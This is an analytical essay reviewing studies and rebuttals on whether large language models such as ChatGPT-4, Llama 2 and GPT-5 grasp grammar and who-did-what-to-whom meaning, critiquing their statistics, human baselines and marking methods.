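ChatGPT-4's one-word score, equivalent to about 32 correct answers out of 40, is a problem for this argument. Someone guessing yes or no would have about one chance in 11,000 of getting 32 or more right. ChatGPT-4 must have been using something in the sentences that correlates with the correct answer. That could still be a shortcut rather than a real analysis of the grammar, and we can't tell which from the overall score.

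The statistical comparisons in the July 2024 preprint are between models, settings and types of respondent. They show how often the models failed but give little indication of why. A breakdown by type of sentence would have helped explain the failures, because trouble with grammar should show up mainly on the passives, while trouble keeping track of the participants in a sentence should get worse as their number grows.

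Marcus, Leivada and their coauthors reasonably object when colleagues see a model pass a language test and conclude that it has the general knowledge the test was meant to measure, since a model can pass for other reasons. They also accept that people can fail for reasons other than lacking that knowledge, as when someone says that Molly was kissed because kissing is usually mutual, but they don't accept this for models. Reply format now looks like one such reason for the models, since changing it moved the typical score from 44% to 69%.

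### Averages, best performers and dates

Averaging 400 people makes sense if the aim is to describe people, but the seven chatbots aren't a sample of a larger group in the same way. They differ in size, design and training data, and the average depends on which ones the researchers picked. Google's chatbot counts twice, because Gemini was the successor to Bard. Replacing Bard with a second model as good as ChatGPT-4 would have raised the pooled accuracy by about seven points, probably enough to change the result from "at chance" to "above chance". Rakshit and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to combine data across models for this reason. Dentella and colleagues report the differences between models in the paper, but the abstract doesn't mention that one of them got 83%.

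The researchers anticipated the objection that the technology should be judged by its best model, so they compared ChatGPT-4 with the best people. Of the 400 participants, 51 made no mistakes, but ChatGPT-4 made some. The researchers therefore conclude that even the best model is significantly worse than the best humans.

This comparison is unfair to ChatGPT-4. The researchers chose the 51 people because they had perfect scores, so any model could at best tie with them. To do so, ChatGPT-4 also had to get 240 replies right, while each person had to get only 60 right.

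Luck probably also helped some of the 51. Suppose that every participant had the same 90% chance of getting each of 20 questions right and always repeated the same answer. Each would then have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of a perfect score, and we would expect 49 perfect scores among 400 people. This is only a rough check, because participants surely differed in ability and their answers weren't perfectly stable. But 51 perfect scores don't prove that there was an elite group whom ChatGPT-4 failed to match. It would be more useful to know how many of the 400 people scored below 83%. With an average of 90%, a good many probably did, though the typical person still did better than ChatGPT-4.

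The study can't establish a permanent limit, because it compares models at one point in time. The scores also vary a great deal. ChatGPT-3.5 did not beat chance, while ChatGPT-4, from the same company and built on the same basic method of learning to predict text, got 83%. A reader in early 2024 could have seen these results as evidence of rapid progress just as easily as evidence of a missing component.

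Marcus, Leivada and their colleagues mostly limit their conclusion to the models of the time. They write of "current" models and say that describing them as understanding language may not be justified "at present". Leivada (2025) dropped this qualification when she wrote that reasoning cannot emerge from statistical inference, a stronger claim than the data support. Rakshit and colleagues report that reasoning models have since answered all 40 questions correctly. A defender of the original conclusion could fairly reply that training a model to work through a problem adds something that plain text prediction lacks, but would then be accepting that the missing ability can be learned, without anyone building in a compositional operator by hand.

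Dentella and colleagues ask what these errors mean for people who put medical or legal questions to a chatbot, where it may matter a great deal who did what to whom. They did not test medical or legal texts, so the error rates don't carry over directly. But a user who asks a question only once can't tell whether the same model would give a different answer the next time, and there was a real risk of this with the models on sale in early 2024.

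## Retests and reanalyses by critics

The retest of the chatbot study grew out of an older dispute about prompting, in which Marcus took no part. For *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences, half of them correct, was grammatical. Each model judged every sentence ten times. Eighty people judged the same sentences, with each person seeing one of eight sentence types.

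The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered yes 74.7% of the time, which means they accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences but also about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. People did far better than the models on the ungrammatical sentences, but there was no significant difference on the grammatical ones. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar.

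### Pairs of sentences or single sentences

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues objected that a model may have learned the grammar without being able to talk about it. They instead compared the log probabilities of paired sentences that differed only in the feature under test.

The models passed on all or nearly all pairs for seven of the eight types. The exception was nested sentences like the one about the patient, the nurse and the clinic, where people were below chance too, at 47.1%. The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its counterpart, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7 for both versions of GPT-3.

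Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marks "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves" as ungrammatical, but many English speakers use "themselves" for one person, and one group of participants accepted every sentence of this type. It also marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, although 43% of judgments on such sentences were favourable. Calling all of these judgments lapses of attention seems wrong to me, because some of the participants speak a slightly different English from the one in the key.

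The people and the models had also received different instructions. People pressed one key for correct and another for incorrect, while the models could give open-ended answers. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model except the older version of GPT-3. Both versions of GPT-3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people.

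Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that this method sets different standards for people and models. A person judges one sentence at a time and needs no counterpart to compare it with. They argued that if probabilities reflect grammaticality, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for the older GPT-3 and 58% for the newer one, about the same as when the models answered in words. They later got between 55% and 61% for 13 other models.

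This cut-off test is also unfair, because a sentence's log probability depends heavily on its length. Suppose each word has a probability of 1 in 20. A correct 20-word sentence then has a log probability of about −60, and a correct 10-word sentence about −30. A cut-off could accept the long sentence and reject a short one with a mistake only if the mistake made the short one more than about e³⁰ times less probable. A system with perfect knowledge of English grammar could therefore fail this test. Researchers compare matched pairs to remove the effect of length.

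Still, the reply has a point about what the pairs can show. They show that a model's probabilities carry information about grammar, but GPT-3 could not use that information to answer a plain question, even with the same instructions people got. Leivada's group also objected that Hu and colleagues had marked some answers too leniently, accepting "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct because it ended with the letter C.

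The two sides were partly defending different claims. Leivada's group calls it a paradox to describe models as human-like and then excuse them from tests that work for humans. This objection is reasonable if the claim is that models behave like people, but less so as an argument that they have not learned the grammar, because a system could know the grammar and still be bad at the task. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes the mistake of holding models to human standards without adequate justification and refusing to consider that real competence might differ from ours.

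### The same kind of test with ChatGPT-4

The results depended as much on the choice of model as on the choice of method. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), Dentella, Günther and Leivada repeated the prompting test on four of the eight sentence types, using replies collected from Bard and ChatGPT-4 in September 2023. ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the people in the earlier study.

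The paper nevertheless concluded that models do not comprehend language on a par with humans, because ChatGPT-4's lead came entirely from the grammatical sentences. It got 93.5% of those right, which implies about 67% for the ungrammatical ones, where people did better. It also changed its answer between repetitions more often than people did, 12.5% of the time against 9.6%.

That is a small difference to support such a large conclusion. The study's other measure of stability, how often a respondent gave its less frequent answer to a sentence, showed no significant difference. Accuracy did not differ significantly either when the researchers counted only each respondent's most frequent answer to a sentence. They also ran the models at the public websites' default settings, so some of the variation in the models' answers may come from the temperature.

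The result could also overstate ChatGPT-4's ability. The sentences were already online when the researchers tested it, and they acknowledge that it may have seen them in training.

### People who could not reread

Hu and Mahowald then joined Supantho Rakshit and Adele Goldberg to retest the 40 comprehension questions. They recruited 120 people through Prolific. Half saw the text and the question together, and the other half saw the question only after the text had gone. Accuracy was 85.2% in the first group and 73.0% in the second, compared with about 90% in the original study.

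People averaged 85.2% in the simultaneous condition and 90% in the original study, although the procedures were similar. Rakshit and colleagues attribute the difference to two attention checks included in the original average, such as "The door is red. In this context, is the door red?" Dentella and colleagues say they left the checks out. Their count of 24,000 human replies supports this, because the comprehension questions alone account for all of them.

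The disagreement hardly matters. By the critics' estimate, attention checks made up 5% of the trials. Even if everyone answered them all correctly, including them would raise accuracy only from 85.2% to 85.9%. The rest of the gap must have another cause, such as different participants or the original practice of asking each question three times.

The sequential result is more striking because people's score of 73.0% is below the one-word scores of Falcon (76%) and ChatGPT-4 (81%). Falcon's three-point lead means little on 40 questions, but ChatGPT-4's lead is eight points. Rakshit and colleagues consider the sequential comparison more natural. People usually hear or read a sentence once and go back mainly when they haven't understood it. Looking back and forth between a text and a question is closer to solving a puzzle.

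But the sequential condition handicaps only the people. The critics acknowledge that a model still has the whole text when it answers. In one item that Rakshit and colleagues quote, Cleo kisses Alice, Mary kisses Alice, and Mary kisses both Cleo and Alice. The question is whether Mary was kissed. A person may understand every word and still forget who kissed whom by the time the question appears. In ordinary reading, the reader would know something about the people named, which would make them easier to remember.

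Dentella and colleagues made a similar point in their 2025 study, writing that tests that restrict rereading may change the result because humans and models have different memory limits. The simultaneous condition is better for comparing humans and models that have the same information. In that condition, people outscored every model from the original study, but they led ChatGPT-4's one-word score by only about four points.

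### Returned kisses and unstated facts

In 16 of the 40 questions, the action is kissing, hugging or greeting. People often return these actions, so a reader may infer that somebody who kissed Alice was kissed back. Dentella and colleagues had mentioned such reciprocal verbs as a possible reason for human errors. Rakshit and colleagues found that people gave significantly fewer target answers to the 16 questions in both the new data and the original data.

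If the coefficient of −1.7 for the original participants is in log-odds, a reciprocal verb cut their odds of giving a target answer to less than a fifth. Somebody who got 95% of the other questions right would get about 78% of these right. Bard and Gemini had the same weakness, with coefficients of about −2. This undermines the original claim that the models' errors were "distinctly non-human", at least for these two models and these verbs.

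However, models and people can make the same errors for different reasons. The critics quote Mixtral's explanation of why Mary was kissed in the example above. It begins with the suggestion that Mary "might have witnessed or joined the act" when Cleo kissed Alice. A person who assumes that kisses are returned would not reason this way. Mixtral's answer matches a common human error, but its explanation looks more like confusion about who was involved.

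The questions whose answer is no also have a more general problem. The original authors deliberately kept negation out of the texts, so no text states that something did not happen. "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" does not rule out that somebody kissed Molly. No is correct only if the text mentions everything relevant. Most people will assume this in a quiz, but strictly speaking "the text doesn't say" is a defensible answer to half of the 40 questions. This defence doesn't cover Gemini's reply about whether Franck was read to, where the answer was yes.

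### Llama 2's probabilities and two perfect scores

The log probabilities of Llama-2-70B gave the clearest evidence against the original study's conclusion. In that study, the model's written replies were right 66% of the time. Rakshit and colleagues gave the same model each text and question, followed by either "Yes" or "No", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The target answer was more probable on all 40 items.

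A preference for yes can't produce this result, because it would get only 20 items right. Guessing would produce it about once in a trillion attempts. The model's probabilities must therefore have reflected who did what to whom, or something very closely tied to it. The probabilities of the two answers were closer together for reciprocal verbs, so the model was less certain on the same questions that people found hard.

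The 66% figure is still the relevant measure of how reliable Llama 2 was for its users, but the probabilities change the explanation for its wrong replies. If the information was there on every item, those replies are weak evidence that the model had no way of combining words into sentence meanings. The problem could lie in how it turned that information into a reply.

Other differences between the tests may also have contributed to the rise from 66% to 100%. The critics measured log probabilities for one question at a time, while the original replies came from a public interface, where earlier questions and random word choices could have affected them. Asking Llama 2 for one-word answers under the new conditions would separate the effect of these differences from the effect of using log probabilities.

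Rakshit and colleagues also tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, by asking them the questions in the ordinary way. Both answered every question correctly in three runs at a temperature of 0. They therefore also beat the people in the simultaneous condition, who had the text in front of them.

The comprehension questions may have been in GPT-5's training text, which could explain its result. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, more than a year after Dentella and colleagues had posted a preprint with a link to their questions and data. The critics wrote new sentences for their grammaticality judgment test to avoid this problem, but they used the original comprehension questions for GPT-5. Testing it on forty new questions with different names and verbs would have been an easy check.

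Exposure can't explain the result for Llama 2, the same model that scored 66%. Meta released it before the original experiment in December 2023, and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change after release.

### Marking the long replies again

The original authors marked the open-length replies themselves. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 new participants to mark all 840 replies again, with at least five people judging the replies to each item. They overturned an original mark only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. Under this rule, 191 replies changed from inaccurate to accurate and 54 from accurate to inaccurate, a net gain for the models of 137 replies, or 16.3 percentage points.

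At least one of the original marks was a plain mistake. A text stated that "Andrew was laughed at by Molly", and the question was whether Andrew was laughed at. Falcon replied that yes, Molly had laughed at him, and the authors marked this wrong.

Other cases are a matter of opinion. Asked whether Molly had hugged John, Mixtral replied that there was not enough information to tell. The target answer was no. The reply is literally true, since the text doesn't mention whether she did, but it doesn't reflect the assumption that the question calls for.

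In the preprint of the retest, Goldberg and colleagues cited a reply as an example of a coding error, but I would have marked it wrong too. Llama 2 correctly answered that Mary was not kissed, but its explanation was that she was "the recipient of the kisses" and that therefore nobody had kissed her. The original rules allowed a lenient mark for an open-length reply only if it contained no clear error, and this one obviously got the roles backwards.

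The new judges could also make mistakes. People get about 15% of these questions wrong even with the text in view, and a judge who thinks that kisses are returned will accept a reply that says so. The judges often disagreed with each other, too. At the 80% threshold, they confirmed about 275 of the original marks and overturned 245, leaving about 320 replies, or 38%, without a clear verdict.

Adding 16.3 points to the original 44% for a typical model would bring it to about 60%. This would remove much of the difference between the open-length and one-word settings but still leave the models well behind people. There are no human explanations to mark by the same standard, because even the participants who were free to write more replied in one word, as Dentella and colleagues confirm.

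### The seven example sentences

The 2024 paper opens with ten difficult sentences that GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 had judged. Each model got only one right, the sentence about the key to the drawers. The paper uses these failures to motivate its main experiment but gives no human judgments for comparison. The critics asked their 120 participants to rate seven of the ten sentences from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical).

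They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate new sentences of the same types, once with the same instructions as the people and once with a request for the ratings that professional linguists would give. These are the ratings in the preprint:

| Original sentence | Idealised judgment | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o as a linguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs dogs dog dogs" | Grammatical | 2.08 | 2 | 7 |
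| "Fish fishermen catch eat worms" | Grammatical | 2.19 | 3 | 7 |
| "The key to the drawers are on the table" | Ungrammatical | 4.71 | 2 | 2 |
| "The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria" | Ungrammatical | 3.76 | 2 | 2 |
| "More people have been to Russia than I have" | Ungrammatical | 4.85 | 5 | 6 |
| "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" | Grammatical | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |
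| "The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack" | Ungrammatical | 1.71 | 5 | 7 |

Rakshit and colleagues report that people disagreed with the idealised judgment on six of the seven sentences. This count depends on treating any rating above 3.5 as acceptance, but the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4. With 4 as the dividing line, people rejected the sentence about the village, which matches the idealised judgment.

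The dog sentence, as printed, has only four words and lacks the main verb, but Dentella and colleagues give it the meaning of the five-word version later put to o3-mini. The people who rejected it were right, and so were GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5, if they received it as printed. With both corrections, people disagreed with the formal analysis on four of the seven sentences, so these sentences are still a poor measure of whether a model judges like an ordinary speaker.

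Goldberg and colleagues write that people recognise the sentence about the doctor, one of the last two in the table, as ungrammatical. But people gave an even lower rating to the other, about the patient, which is complete and grammatical. They probably rejected both because they could not make sense of them, not because they noticed a missing verb in one. GPT-4o also rated the incomplete sentence higher than the complete one when it had the same instructions as the people.

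GPT-4o's agreement with people varied with the wording of the request. In the published version, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 when the critics just asked for grammaticality judgments, and at 0.89 when they asked it to answer as a "usage-based" linguist, who treats grammar as a skill learned from use. The test used only seven sentences, too few for the lower figure to mean much, and in the preprint, the ratings under plain instructions have almost no correlation with people's (about −0.03).

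When Rakshit and colleagues asked how a syntactician in Chomsky's tradition would judge the seven sentences, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 each matched the idealised judgment on five. They regard this flexibility as a strength, since human judgments also vary with education and profession. But they also told the models that grammaticality has nothing to do with how easy a sentence is to understand. Giving people the same explanation would show how much of their disagreement with the formal analysis comes from a different idea of what "grammatical" means.
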